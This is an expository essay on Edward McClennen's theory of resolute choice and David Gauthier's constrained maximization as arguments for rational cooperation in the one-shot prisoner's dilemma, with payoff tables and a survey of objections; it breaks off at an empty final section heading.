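# McClennen's "Prisoner's Dilemma and Resolute Choice" and the rationality of cooperation

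## The prisoner's dilemma and Gauthier's constrained maximization

"Prisoner's Dilemma and Resolute Choice", a short 1985 essay by the philosopher Edward McClennen, argues that two rational players who meet only once in a prisoner's dilemma can cooperate if each knows the other is rational. They do this by resolving to cooperate and then acting on that resolve. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. The orthodox view in game theory is that rational players who meet only once in such a game will refuse.

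The essay appeared in *Paradoxes of Rationality and Cooperation*, edited by Richmond Campbell and Lanning Sowden. It comes directly after "Maximization Constrained" by David Gauthier, a philosopher who hoped to derive morality from rational self-interest. Like McClennen, Gauthier thought that cooperation in a single play can be rational, but he asked what kind of agent it is advantageous to be, whereas McClennen asked what plan to adopt and carry out. A year later, Gauthier (1986) gave his argument its best-known form in *Morals by agreement*. It was the main rival to McClennen's argument, and most of the difficulties that McClennen faces appeared first in Gauthier's.

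### The dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two suspects in separate cells. Haji (1989), in *The "inescapable" prisoner's dilemma*, tells a version in which a suspect who confesses while his partner stays silent serves one year and the partner serves thirty. If both confess, they serve ten years each, and if both stay silent, they serve two years each. Each suspect shortens his own sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. So both confess and serve ten years, although they could have served two if both had stayed silent.

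The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) has a military example from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, with simpler numbers. Two soldiers man mortars at a mountain pass. If both stay, they halt the enemy but are probably injured. If both flee, the enemy takes the pass and captures them. If only one flees, that soldier escapes and the other dies. Staying counts as "cooperating" and fleeing as "defecting". The payoffs below measure how much each player wants each outcome, with the row player's number first.

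| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **You defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

One option dominates another if it gives the chooser more whatever the others do. Here defecting dominates, because it gives you 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if she defects. You don't need to predict her choice to see this. If the chance that she cooperates is *s*, cooperating is worth 2*s* to you and defecting is worth 3*s* + (1 − *s*) = 1 + 2*s*, which is one unit more for every value of *s*.

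The reasoning assumes that *s* stays the same whichever way you choose. Haji makes this independence the first condition for a genuine prisoner's dilemma. He adds that there must be no hidden choices (nobody can bribe the prosecutor) and no hidden payoffs. If one soldier would be ashamed to run, and the shame matters to him, then the 3 in the table is wrong and he is playing a different game.

Both players therefore defect and get 1 each. This outcome is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither player could do better by changing only his own choice. Economists call an outcome optimal when no alternative gives somebody more and nobody less. Three of the four outcomes are optimal, including the two in which only one player defects. The equilibrium, mutual defection, is the exception, because mutual cooperation gives both players more.

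### Why a promise does not help

Agreeing beforehand to cooperate does not help players who are straightforward maximizers. A straightforward maximizer takes, at each choice, the act with the highest expected utility, given what the others are expected to do. The agreement does not change the payoffs, so defecting still yields one unit more than cooperating. Macintosh (1991), in *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma*, concludes that two straightforward maximizers cannot even make the agreement sincerely, because each already knows that he will have no reason to keep it.

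A binding agreement would change the situation, but the dilemma excludes both ways of binding the players that Mintoff (1993) distinguishes in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*. The players might make themselves physically unable to defect, as Odysseus restrained himself by being tied to the mast. Or they might change the incentives. If each player had to forfeit a deposit worth more than one unit for defecting, cooperating would dominate and there would be no dilemma. Thomas Hobbes's remedy in *Leviathan* also changes the incentives, through a sovereign strong enough to make breach of contract unprofitable.

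Gauthier wanted to show that cooperation can be rational without relying on a sovereign to enforce it. Hobbes's Foole asks why he should keep a covenant once breaking it benefits him, and Gauthier set out to show that the Foole reasons badly even when nobody will punish him. The parties face two problems: they must agree on terms and then keep to them. Gauthier had an elaborate theory of the bargaining, but in a symmetrical game like the prisoner's dilemma any sensible theory recommends that both cooperate, so the whole difficulty is compliance.

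### Choosing a disposition

Gauthier first asked which disposition it is best to bring to dilemmas in general, and then which act is best in the dilemma. He compared the straightforward maximizer with a constrained maximizer, an agent disposed to cooperate in fair and beneficial schemes with those she expects to cooperate, and to maximize straightforwardly with everyone else.

By the definition that Mintoff quotes, a constrained maximizer estimates how likely the others are to cooperate, and cooperates only if she expects to do better than she would if nobody cooperated. With the payoffs above, cooperating is worth 2*s* to her and general defection is worth 1, so she cooperates when *s*, the probability she assigns to the other's cooperation, is above one half. A straightforward maximizer with the same preferences and beliefs instead compares 2*s* with 1 + 2*s*, the expected payoff of defecting,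 and so defects.

The argument for defecting seems at first to apply also to a self-interested person's choice of disposition. Suppose a share *r* of other people will cooperate with you whatever your disposition. A straightforward maximizer exploits them and expects 3*r* + (1 − *r*), or 1 + 2*r*. A constrained maximizer cooperates with them and expects 2*r* + (1 − *r*), or 1 + *r*, so straightforward maximization has the higher expected payoff.

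Gauthier's answer was that the supposition is false. Other people's willingness to cooperate depends on what they take you to be. Start with transparent agents, whose dispositions others can read with certainty, and let *r* be the share of constrained maximizers among them. Nobody cooperates with a known straightforward maximizer, so he gets 1 every time. A constrained maximizer gets 2 when she meets her own kind and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + *r*. The choice between dispositions is then a game of its own:

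| | Other is constrained | Other is straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| **You are constrained** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **You are straightforward** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Constrained maximization never does worse here than straightforward maximization, and it does better whenever a constrained maximizer meets another. The outcome worth 3, exploiting a cooperator, is no longer in the table because a player can't exploit someone who recognizes that he intends to defect.

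Haji thinks that transparency, taken seriously, removes the advantage of constrained maximization. To cooperate safely, a player must know what the other intends to do this time, not just that he is disposed to constraint. But if each player can see that much, each knows that the other will match his choice of silence or confession, and silence is then the better choice for a straightforward maximizer too. The objection is a good one against any version of transparency in which each player's act varies with the other's. It has less force if the players read a settled disposition, formed before either of them acts, because a known straightforward maximizer then faces defection whatever he does.

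### Translucent agents and the inequality

Gauthier thought that real people are translucent rather than transparent, meaning that others can read their dispositions better than by guesswork but not with certainty. Two constrained maximizers may therefore fail to recognize each other and both defect, and a straightforward maximizer may pass himself off as a constrained one.

To see how much of this the argument can withstand, we can scale the payoffs so that exploiting the other player is worth 1, mutual cooperation *u″*, mutual defection *u′*, and being exploited 0. As before, *r* is the share of constrained maximizers in the population. When two constrained maximizers meet, *p* is the chance that they recognize each other and cooperate. When a straightforward maximizer meets a constrained maximizer, *q* is the chance that the straightforward maximizer exploits her.

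A constrained maximizer meets her own kind with probability *r*. She then gets *u″* with probability *p* and *u′* otherwise. With probability 1 − *r* she meets a straightforward maximizer, who leaves her with 0 with probability *q*; otherwise both defect and she gets *u′*. Her expected utility is

r[pu″ + (1 − p)u′] + (1 − r)(1 − q)u′ = u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′.

A straightforward maximizer gets 1 when he meets a constrained maximizer and fools her, and *u′* in every other case:

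r[q + (1 − q)u′] + (1 − r)u′ = u′ + rq(1 − u′).

Both start from *u′*, what everyone gets if nobody ever cooperates. Constraint adds the gains from successful cooperation and subtracts the losses to cheats; the straightforward maximizer adds what he makes by cheating. Setting her total above his and dividing through by rq(u″ − u′) gives the condition for constraint to pay:

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)].

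*Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) reproduces this inequality from Gauthier's essay. The important quantity is the ratio of *p* to *q*, which compares how well constrained maximizers recognize each other with how often they fail to detect cheats.

Dividing the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 by 3 gives 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. If half the population is constrained, the first term on the right is 2 and the second is 1, so constrained maximizers must recognize each other more than three times as often as straightforward maximizers exploit them. If *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.2, the ratio is 4.5, and a constrained maximizer expects 0.45 while a straightforward maximizer expects 0.40. If *p* falls to 0.5 and *q* stays the same, the ratio drops to 2.5. The constrained maximizer then expects about 0.383 and the straightforward maximizer still expects 0.40, so constraint is no longer advantageous.

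For these payoffs the right-hand side simplifies to 1 + 1/*r*. The threshold is therefore 2 when everybody else is constrained, 3 when half are, and 11 when one in ten is. It also depends on the payoffs. In Haji's own example these are 10, 9, 1 and 0, so cooperation is worth nearly as much as cheating, and the threshold with half the population constrained falls from 3 to 1.25.

For opaque agents, whose dispositions others cannot read at all, the condition always fails. Someone who cannot tell the two types apart is at least as likely to be exploited by a cheat as to reach mutual cooperation with a fellow cooperator, so *p*/*q* is at most 1. The first term on the right is always greater than 1.

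The model leaves out the case in which a constrained maximizer recognizes another who fails to recognize her. She cooperates, he defects, and he exploits her without meaning to. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, amends the argument to allow for this accidental exploitation. With the payoffs used here the amendment hardly matters, because the victim's 0 and the exploiter's 3 average 1.5, halfway between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. With other payoffs, the amendment could move the threshold in either direction.

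### Does a good disposition make a rational act?

Suppose the inequality holds and you have become a constrained maximizer. If you face another constrained maximizer in the dilemma and still prefer 3 to 2, why should you cooperate?

Macintosh presses this point by having the players move in sequence. You and the other player each reveal a disposition, then she acts, then you act. Before she acts, you benefit from being disposed to cooperate, because that disposition induces her to cooperate. Once she has acted, your disposition can no longer influence her, and you would benefit from being disposed to defect instead. By Gauthier's test, a rational act expresses the disposition that benefits you. If you apply that test when it is your turn to act, you should change your disposition and defect. She can foresee this, so she will not cooperate either.

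One could naturally reply that the disposition is permanent, but Macintosh thinks it would then force the act without justifying it. His earlier paper, *Two Gauthiers?* (1989), describes such an agent as having "rationally causally configured oneself to behave irrationally". It offers Gauthier two ways to understand constraint. If constraint is a mechanism, like a compulsion induced by hypnosis, cooperating is neither voluntary nor rational. If acquiring the disposition means acquiring a new preference for cooperating with like-minded people, cooperating is voluntary, but nothing is being constrained. When cooperating with such a partner is worth more than one extra unit to you, you prefer mutual cooperation to the 3 you would get by cheating, so you are a straightforward maximizer with more cooperative preferences.

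Gauthier explicitly rejected the second description, writing that constrained maximization "is not straightforward maximization in its most effective disguise". He answered the general complaint by changing what the standard of rationality applies to. The received view assesses each choice by whether it maximizes utility. Gauthier assessed dispositions that way, and counted a particular choice as rational if and only if it expresses a rational disposition. On that standard, an act that expresses a rational disposition is itself rational, so Macintosh cannot base an objection on a difference between the two.

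Gauthier also accepted what his principle implies about threats. If it is advantageous to be disposed to carry out a terrible threat, because the disposition deters, then it is rational to carry out the threat after deterrence has failed. He held this view about nuclear retaliation. Many readers will take that as a reason to reject the principle.

The problem with the reply is that which disposition counts as rational depends on when you assess it. Macintosh's sequence is built so that the disposition it was advantageous to adopt last week differs from the one it would be advantageous to have now. Gauthier's standard then yields cooperation only if the earlier assessment has authority over the later one. It may have that authority, but the advantages of having the disposition don't establish this. They explain only why you would want to be bound, which the Foole never denied.

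### One newcomer or two rational choosers

Franssen's main objection concerns the choice of disposition. He argues that Gauthier's calculation fits a single actor who enters a population of people who simply follow their rules and do not choose rationally. When two rational actors face each other and each is choosing a disposition, both will choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions.

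The numbers already on the table show why this matters. Keep *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.2, go back to the original scale, and let two people choose their dispositions at the same time:

| | Other is constrained | Other is straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| **You are constrained** | 1.9, 1.9 | 0.8, 1.4 |
| **You are straightforward** | 1.4, 0.8 | 1, 1 |

You should choose constraint if the other player does, but if she chooses straightforward maximization, you should too, since constraint would only expose you to occasional exploitation. There are therefore two equilibria, and rationality alone does not select the better one. You should choose constraint if you think the chance that she will do so is above two in seven, and the same is true for her. The newcomer does not have this problem because he can look up *r*, which is a fact about the neighbors.

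Gauthier had conceded a good part of this in advance. He wrote of "taking others' dispositions as fixed", and he called the choice among dispositions a heuristic device for asking which disposition serves its owner best. He also granted that constraint would not be advantageous in a world of Fooles. He claimed that it is advantageous in reasonably just company, and that a population of constrained maximizers would be stable once it existed. The table supports the claim about stability, since with these figures nobody gains by unilaterally leaving the top left corner.

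Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, thinks this is enough for a practical theory. As he reads it, the advice to become a constrained maximizer is good for each person in the world as it is, would stay good if others took it, and is good for everyone together. But he finds the argument somewhat strained where Gauthier moves from perfect reasoners in an abstract game to guesses about how readable actual people are and how many are already constrained.

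The argument therefore survives Franssen's objection as advice to people who live among fairly decent neighbors. It is much weaker in the case McClennen wrote about, where nothing is known about two strangers except that both are rational, because they cannot estimate *r* from the people around them.

Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, reports that by 1993 Gauthier had given up several key points of the book and that he rebuilt his theory around McClennen's idea of resoluteness, though he had criticisms of it. He also came to think that the prisoner's dilemma had been the wrong place to start and that the problem to solve was an assurance game, in which each player wants to cooperate provided the other will. The last table above has this structure.

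## McClennen's argument for resolute choice

McClennen approached the prisoner's dilemma through a problem that one person can have alone. His example in the 1985 essay is Ulysses, who has to sail past the Sirens on his way home. Ulysses wants to get home quickly and cheaply, but he knows that once he hears the Sirens he will want to follow them. Before he reaches them, he ranks sailing on and ignoring them as the best outcome, and sailing on and giving in as the worst. In the story, he chooses an option that he ranks between these two. He buys wax for his sailors' ears and rope to tie himself to the mast, and arranges for his first mate to act as his agent. This is precommitment, a costly step that removes or penalizes a later option.

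McClennen held that we need only suppose that Ulysses predicts a change in his preferences. This answers the objection that the Sirens overpower Ulysses, so that his case has nothing to do with rational choice. *Rational Self-Commitment* (Verbeek 2007) moves the story to a modern street, where McClennen's reading is the natural one. Ulysses is walking home from the office to have dinner with Penelope and passes a bar called the Sirens. He would rather go home, but he foresees that he will prefer a few beers once his friends call out to him. If he then goes in, his preferences have changed, but he can still reason.

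### Sophisticated and resolute choosers

A plan specifies what to do at each choice point the agent may reach. A sophisticated chooser predicts what he will want later and picks the best plan compatible with that prediction. Ulysses therefore works backward from the island. He predicts that he would give in there, so he rules out the plan of sailing on and ignoring the Sirens. That leaves giving in or having himself bound, and he chooses to be bound and buys the rope. The economist Robert Strotz recommended this procedure in 1956 and called it consistent planning.

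A resolute chooser picks the best plan at the outset and lets it govern his later choices. He resolves to ignore the Sirens, hears them, and sails past without being tied to the mast. McClennen called the sophisticated result second best because both men get home, but the sophisticated chooser has spent money on protection against himself. In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, McClennen (1993) added two less obvious drawbacks. The man tied to the mast has given up his freedom, and he can do nothing if something unexpected happens, such as a mutiny. A resolute chooser remains flexible, since his resolve holds only as long as events turn out as he expected.

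Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* compares the approaches using an example from the economist Peter Hammond. Someone would most like to take an addictive drug while it is harmless and then stop. His second choice is never to start, and his last is to become an addict. A myopic chooser, who ignores the coming change in his preferences, plans to stop but becomes an addict. A sophisticated chooser never starts. A resolute chooser takes the drug for a while and then stops.

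McClennen's argument would be terrible advice about drugs, but he did not mean it to cover such cases. In 1993 he set aside physical addiction and Sirens who literally overwhelm the will. He also granted that the case for resoluteness is weaker for people who doubt their own capacity for rational choice. Someone who can't tell whether a coming temptation will overwhelm their will should probably precommit, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast.

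The plan also has to be good for the later self, or resolve would be a kind of tyranny over him. Verbeek has a nice example of an 11-year-old boy who finds girls repellent and foresees that he will change his mind. He would be foolish to resolve now to avoid them for life. McClennen restricted his argument to plans that serve both selves better than precommitment would. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, illustrates this with Irene, who wants to diet, expects to abandon the diet, and considers having her dentist wire her jaw shut:

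| | Keep to the diet | Wire the jaw | Abandon the diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Irene when she plans** | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| **Irene when she is tempted** | 3 | 1 | 5 |

At both times Irene prefers dieting to having her jaw wired, so resolving to diet is better for both her earlier and later selves than having a dentist wire it. Piper suggests that relief at having escaped the wire can motivate the later Irene to keep to the diet. But by then her jaw is free, and abandoning the diet is worth 5 to her while keeping to it is worth 3. The option of wiring her jaw is relevant only if she compares whole plans, including the parts that are already past.

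### Separability and the pragmatic test

Sophisticated choosers assume that she should not. In *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, McClennen (1988) identified this assumption as a principle of separability, under which an agent should make a later choice as if it were a new problem, whatever plan she adopted earlier. If Irene follows this principle, she considers only the 5 and the 3, and abandons the diet.

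In 1993 McClennen distinguished separability from the idea that rational people choose by consequences, though the two are easily confused. Consequences alone do not settle what Ulysses should do at the island, because his earlier and later preferences rank the same consequences differently. A further principle is needed to let the later preferences decide. Resolute choosers also judge by consequences, but they consider those of whole plans.

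McClennen considered two defenses of separability. The first is that only present preferences can move a person to act, since causes do not work at a distance. He agreed, but pointed out that a person may now prefer to do what she planned. The second is that consistency requires an agent who faces the same options to choose the same way, however she arrived at them. He replied that this is an intuition, and that forty years of debate had shown that many people have the opposite one.

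McClennen proposed that a principle is a requirement of rationality only if agents who violate it do worse by their own aims. The best argument for using this test against separability is that sophisticated choosers already rely on it to reject myopia. They point out that a trader can lead a myopic chooser into a sure loss through a series of exchanges that each look attractive at the time. McClennen's case for being resolute has the same form, since resolute choosers do better than those who must spend resources on precommitment.

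In his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, McClennen applied this pragmatic approach mainly to one person's choices among gambles. Lotito explains the issue using a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. But most also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million.

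Both problems can be split into two stages. In the first stage, there is an 89 percent chance that the problem ends, paying $1 million in the first problem and nothing in the second. Otherwise the person chooses between a certain $1 million and a gamble with a 10 in 11 chance of paying $5 million. Planning ahead, he wants the certain million in the first problem and the gamble in the second. But if he reaches the second stage, he faces the same options in both problems. If he treats each choice as a new problem, he must choose the same way both times and depart from one of his plans, whereas a resolute chooser carries out both plans.

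The pragmatic test also favors resolute choice in the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a result that many people find absurd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) discusses the puzzle. A billionaire offers to pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if at midnight tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. By the afternoon you will either have the money or not, so you will have no reason to drink. If you realize this tonight, you will find it hard to form the intention. A resolute chooser forms it, collects the million and drinks the toxin.

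McClennen and Gauthier both accepted that drinking the toxin is rational for someone who did well to adopt the plan. But Ulysses gets home by carrying out his resolve, whereas drinking the toxin does nothing to earn the money, which is paid for the intention alone. An argument that works for Ulysses may therefore fail for the toxin drinker. The prisoner's dilemma has something in common with both cases.

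### From one chooser to two

In the 1985 essay, McClennen treated the two players much as he had treated Ulysses's two selves. Rational players who know each other to be rational can do fairly well by binding themselves or arranging incentives, but they can do better by simply resolving to cooperate. Suppose that a device for making defection unprofitable costs each player 0.5:

| | What both do | Payoff to each |
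|---|---|---|
| **Neither a device nor resolve** | Defect | 1 |
| **Sophisticated players with a device** | Cooperate and pay 0.5 | 1.5 |
| **Resolute players** | Cooperate | 2 |

If the device's cost *c* is less than 1, sophisticated players buy it, and resolute players do better than they do by *c*. If it costs more than 1, it is not worth buying, and resolute players do better by 1, the difference in payoff between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

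The analogy with Ulysses is loose, because he contends only with himself. In 1993, McClennen used an intermediate game in which only one of two players is tempted to exploit the other. In a simplified version with the payoffs used here, the other player moves first. If she defects, you defect too and both get 1. If she cooperates, you can cooperate, for 2 each, or defect, for 3 to you and 0 to her. If you treated your turn as a new problem, you would take the 3. She foresees this and defects, so you end up with 1. She would cooperate if she could count on you, so only your own later choice keeps you from getting 2, which McClennen described as a quarrel with your own future self.

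In the prisoner's dilemma both players face the temptation, and neither sees the other's choice before making her own. The full argument for cooperating there runs as follows:

1. The players know each other to be rational.
2. Each can tell how the other will choose, so neither can exploit the other.
3. Both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
4. A supposed requirement of rationality that leaves agents worse off by their own aims is no requirement.
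5. Separability leaves these players worse off, with 1 each, or 1.5 if they buy a device, instead of 2.
6. So separability is not a requirement of rationality here, and rational players will resolve to cooperate and act on the resolve.

McClennen developed this argument over several years. The 1985 essay considers players who know each other to be rational, and compares binding themselves with resolving. In the 1988 article he formulated separability and worked out the second premise for transparent players. The fourth premise comes from his later work on dynamic choice, including the 1990 book. His 1993 article combines these parts and applies them to the prisoner's dilemma.

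The second premise had changed by 1993. Gauthier's transparent agents read each other's dispositions, whereas McClennen's players share knowledge of the game and of each other's rationality, so each can anticipate any conclusion the other reaches by reasoning. Two strangers could meet this condition without knowing how many cooperators live nearby.

He thought it also removed the problem of assurance. If rationality prescribes defection, there is nothing to be assured of, and if it prescribes cooperation, each player can count on the other. This reasoning is sound as long as rationality prescribes a single answer, but the fourth and fifth premises have to show which answer that is.

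McClennen also thought cooperation could be rational when defectors ran no risk of being caught. In Plato's *Republic*, Gyges seizes a throne with the help of a ring that makes him invisible. McClennen imagined that everybody owns such a ring and loses more from other people's rings than he gains from his own. They all do better if nobody uses the rings, and since they are in the same position, there is no basis for advising some to use theirs and others to refrain. He applied similar reasoning to a dilemma that the same players repeat a known number of times. The usual argument is that they defect in the last round, therefore also in the one before it, and so on back to the first. If it is rational to cooperate in the last round, this argument fails at its first step.

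The fifth premise requires a version of separability for simultaneous choices. McClennen's version compares the game with a bet against nature. Suppose that the weather, rather than another player, determined whether you got the payoffs in the left column of the matrix or those in the right. You would defect, since that gives you one unit more either way. Under separability, you should also defect against another player if you think she is as likely to cooperate as the weather is to give you the better column. McClennen rejected this because you would be treating the other player as part of nature, even though she is reasoning about you.

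This is the hardest step in the argument to accept. In the game where she moves first, your resolve benefits you because she foresees it and responds by cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, on the standard view, her best response to your cooperation is to defect. She cooperates only if she too has given up separability. If she is going to cooperate, your own cooperation adds nothing to your payoff, much as drinking the toxin gains nothing for someone who already has the million dollars.

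McClennen nevertheless insisted that he was applying a standard of individual rationality rather than asking what would be best for the pair. He wrote in 1988 that rational people who know each other to be rational "owe it to themselves to choose cooperatively", since they advance their own interests by doing so. That is true if the only alternative to both cooperating is both defecting. But a player who takes the other's choice as given will point to a third possibility, defecting while the other cooperates, which is worth 3. McClennen must reply that no rational player could expect to reach that outcome.

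### Preferences among acts

A resolute player prefers 3 to 2 but settles for 2, so she seems to act against her own preferences at the last moment. Some theorists think this is impossible. According to Verbeek, Jon Elster, a theorist of precommitment, holds that preferring one option to another simply means choosing it when offered both. On that view, nobody can choose against her preferences, and Ulysses needs the rope because a decision alone would not restrain him.

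McClennen accepted much of this in 1985. He wrote that if an agent chooses A rather than B, there is a perfectly good sense in which she really prefers A. But he concluded from this that the resolute player prefers cooperating to defecting when the time comes, and so she still maximizes. What she maximizes depends on the context. The same player would prefer to defect if the weather, rather than another player, determined the columns of the payoff matrix, or if she knew the other player would defect.

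Her preferences among outcomes do not change. She would still rather have 3 than 2, and she has not started to care about the other player's payoff. In the 1988 article, McClennen denied only that preferences among outcomes must by themselves settle preferences among acts. Philosophers disagree about whether someone with these preferences among acts still faces a prisoner's dilemma.

McClennen knew that preferences that vary with context are often viewed with suspicion. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had shown that people's choices change with how a problem is described, and McClennen agreed that such shifts can be irrational. But he argued that context-dependent preferences are sometimes useful, and therefore rational. By 1993 he was saying that resolute agents choose as if they valued keeping to their plans. The gains from planning give them a reason to do so, so this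 is not an arbitrary taste.

Lotito's summary of McClennen's 1990 book can give a different impression of resolute choice. Lotito writes that the resolute agent acts on his plan even when it calls for a choice that he "disprefers". This is consistent with McClennen's 1985 claim if the agent disprefers that choice considered as a new problem but prefers it as part of his plan. If he disprefers it in every sense, he is not maximizing at the moment of choice, and the 1985 claim is false.

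The claim was important to McClennen because it separated him from Gauthier. In the essay he described Gauthier as maximizing utility at the level of dispositions, and himself as maximizing it at the level of particular choices. Gauthier's constrained maximizer passes up the act that would give her most when she cooperates. McClennen's resolute chooser does what she prefers at the time, and he thought it perhaps misleading to call her constrained.

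McClennen can therefore avoid Macintosh's complaint that Gauthier makes it rational to acquire a disposition to act irrationally. But he then has to explain why a player who ranks the outcomes as the dilemma requires should prefer to cooperate when the time comes to act. He answers that agents who form such preferences do better, which is very close to what Gauthier said about dispositions. In 1993, McClennen wrote that a sophisticated chooser has a reason to alter her disposition. He added in a note that his argument paralleled Gauthier's, and that the differences between them were not very significant for that article's purposes.

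## Objections to resolute choice and the replies

### Players who can read each other

McClennen's fifth premise is that players do worse if they follow separability than if they are resolute. Haji objects that if each player can tell how the other will choose, as McClennen's second premise says, straightforward maximizers will cooperate too. He makes the same objection to Gauthier's argument about transparent agents.

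Haji keeps his payoffs of 10, 9, 1 and 0, and supposes that each suspect matches the other's choice with a probability of 0.99. Confessing then has an expected payoff of 1.09, and staying silent 8.91. The same calculation works for the payoffs used here, with *c* as the probability that the other player matches your choice. Cooperating gives you 2 if she matches you and 0 otherwise, so it is worth 2*c*. Defecting gives you 1 if she matches you and 3 otherwise, so it is worth *c* + 3(1 − *c*), or 3 − 2*c*. Cooperating is worth more whenever *c* is above 3/4. At Haji's figure of 0.99, cooperating is worth 1.98 and defecting 1.02.

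This calculation treats your act as evidence about what the other player will do. Evidential decision theory endorses that, since it weights each outcome by its probability given your act. Causal decision theory counts only what the act brings about. Your act doesn't affect the other player's choice, so defecting is worth one unit more whatever the chance that she cooperates. A high *c* means that people who defect usually find that the other player has defected too. To a causal theorist, this makes defecting bad news about the other player's choice, but cooperating wouldn't change it.

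Two straightforward maximizers who reason causally and predict each other perfectly will therefore both defect. They get 1 while resolute players get 2, so the fifth premise survives. Haji also describes his suspects as if one would change his act in response to the other's. In that case even causal decision theory recommends silence, but the choices are no longer independent, and by Haji's own definition the game is not a prisoner's dilemma. McClennen had already conceded this in a note to his 1988 article. He imagined players who announce their choices and may revise them until neither wants to change, after which a referee carries the choices out. Nobody can defect alone under these rules, so straightforward maximizers cooperate without being resolute.

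Haji extends the argument to Ulysses, claiming that sophisticated and resolute choice give the same result if Ulysses's earlier and later selves are transparent to each other. This seems wrong, because the sophisticated Ulysses already foresees exactly what he will do at the island, which is why he buys the rope.

Haji's argument about players who cannot read each other is harder to answer. For a resolute chooser, planning to defect is better than planning to cooperate, whatever the other player does. Dominance applies to plans as well as acts, so resolute players defect too. McClennen has to reply that rational players can always read each other, because each can reproduce the other's reasoning. A player who finds a good argument for defecting must expect the other to have found it as well, so the real alternatives are that both get 2 or both get 1.

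But a causal theorist will say that this reply treats one player's choice as settling what both do, which is the evidential reasoning that McClennen had to reject to keep his fifth premise. He could answer that the players are asking which principle is rational for both of them, which is different from treating an act as evidence. That is true, but a player who concludes that the principle prescribes cooperation, and who expects the other to follow it, can still get 3 by defecting.

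### Preferring to cooperate

Haji doubts that resolute players who cooperate were ever in a prisoner's dilemma, since a player in one must rank defecting alone above mutual cooperation. If she acts on that ranking, she defects. If, when the time comes, she most prefers to carry out a cooperative plan, she lacks the preferences that define the dilemma. Haji thus denies that the conclusion is about the prisoner's dilemma, without disputing the premises.

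McClennen replies that the payoffs describe preferences among outcomes, whereas the resolute player's preference for cooperating concerns acts. We could test for this difference by offering her the outcomes as gifts, with no other player involved. She would take the one with a payoff of 3. A player who cooperates out of sympathy or shame might turn it down, because she dislikes the outcome itself. The resolute player therefore differs from someone whose payoffs the matrix misdescribes.

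The reply is weaker against an argument that Macintosh developed against the economist Amartya Sen. Sen had suggested that a moral person might keep the selfish ranking of outcomes but act as if she had a more cooperative one. Macintosh objects that the two rankings contradict each other. Preferring to cooperate with a cooperator rather than defect against her already means preferring one outcome of the game to another, so the same person ranks the outcome worth 2 above the outcome worth 3 and also the reverse. McClennen can avoid the contradiction as long as the outcome worth 3 is unavailable, because the resolute player then compares only mutual cooperation and mutual defection. His answer to the preference problem therefore depends on his second premise.

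Many economists would object that payoffs summarize what a player would choose, so if a player cooperates, the payoffs must have been wrong. The game theorist Ken Binmore takes this view, on which rational cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is a contradiction in terms. This definition of payoffs is useful in economics, but it makes "rational players defect" true by stipulation. It doesn't help Ullmann-Margalit's soldier, who wants to escape unharmed, decide whether to stay at his mortar.

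### Revising preferences instead

Macintosh accepts that rational players can cooperate but denies that a resolution explains how. In a note to *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality* (1992), he says that resolutions cannot make non-maximizing choices rational. If you still want the payoff of 3 when you act, having resolved to take the payoff of 2 gives you no reason to take it. This objection targets McClennen's last step, where he infers from the failure of separability that it is rational to act on the resolve.

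His alternative is to change what you want. The preferences that define the dilemma also prevent you from making a commitment that would benefit you, so by their own standard you should replace them before you play. Macintosh then asks which preferences should take their place. Simply caring about the other player won't do, because someone who has not changed could exploit you. Sen's other suggestion was to rank mutual cooperation first and exploiting a cooperator second:

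| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **You defect** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player with these preferences cooperates if she thinks the other is more likely than not to do so. This works well if each can see the other's choice. But when the choices are secret, she can't predict what he will do just from knowing that he shares her preferences, and both may defect out of caution.

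Under Macintosh's own, more elaborate proposal, you should most want to defect against anyone likely to defect and anyone who would cooperate or defect unconditionally. Next you should want mutual cooperation, then to cooperate with people who share these first two priorities, and only then to exploit them. These preferences are not especially kind, since they allow you to exploit unconditional cooperators. But when two people have them and know it, each prefers cooperating with the other to exploiting the other.

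Macintosh thought you should drop the dispositions in Gauthier's theory once the other player has acted. Preferences have an advantage here, because someone who has really come to prefer mutual cooperation has no such reason to change back. The difficulty is acquiring that preference. Verbeek points out in *Justifying Rational Choice* that we typically find ourselves with the preferences we have, and that seeing a reason to want different ones may not be enough to change them. Macintosh also assumes that the players know each other's preferences, so his solution needs about as much transparency as McClennen's.

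Macintosh's and McClennen's views may be close. Macintosh wrote in 1992 that McClennen might already hold a view like his, in which case Macintosh was developing McClennen's idea. Since McClennen said that the resolute player prefers cooperating when she acts, he can agree that every rational act maximizes something. They still disagree about whether she can acquire that preference while continuing to rank 3 above 2.

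### Once the benefit is secure

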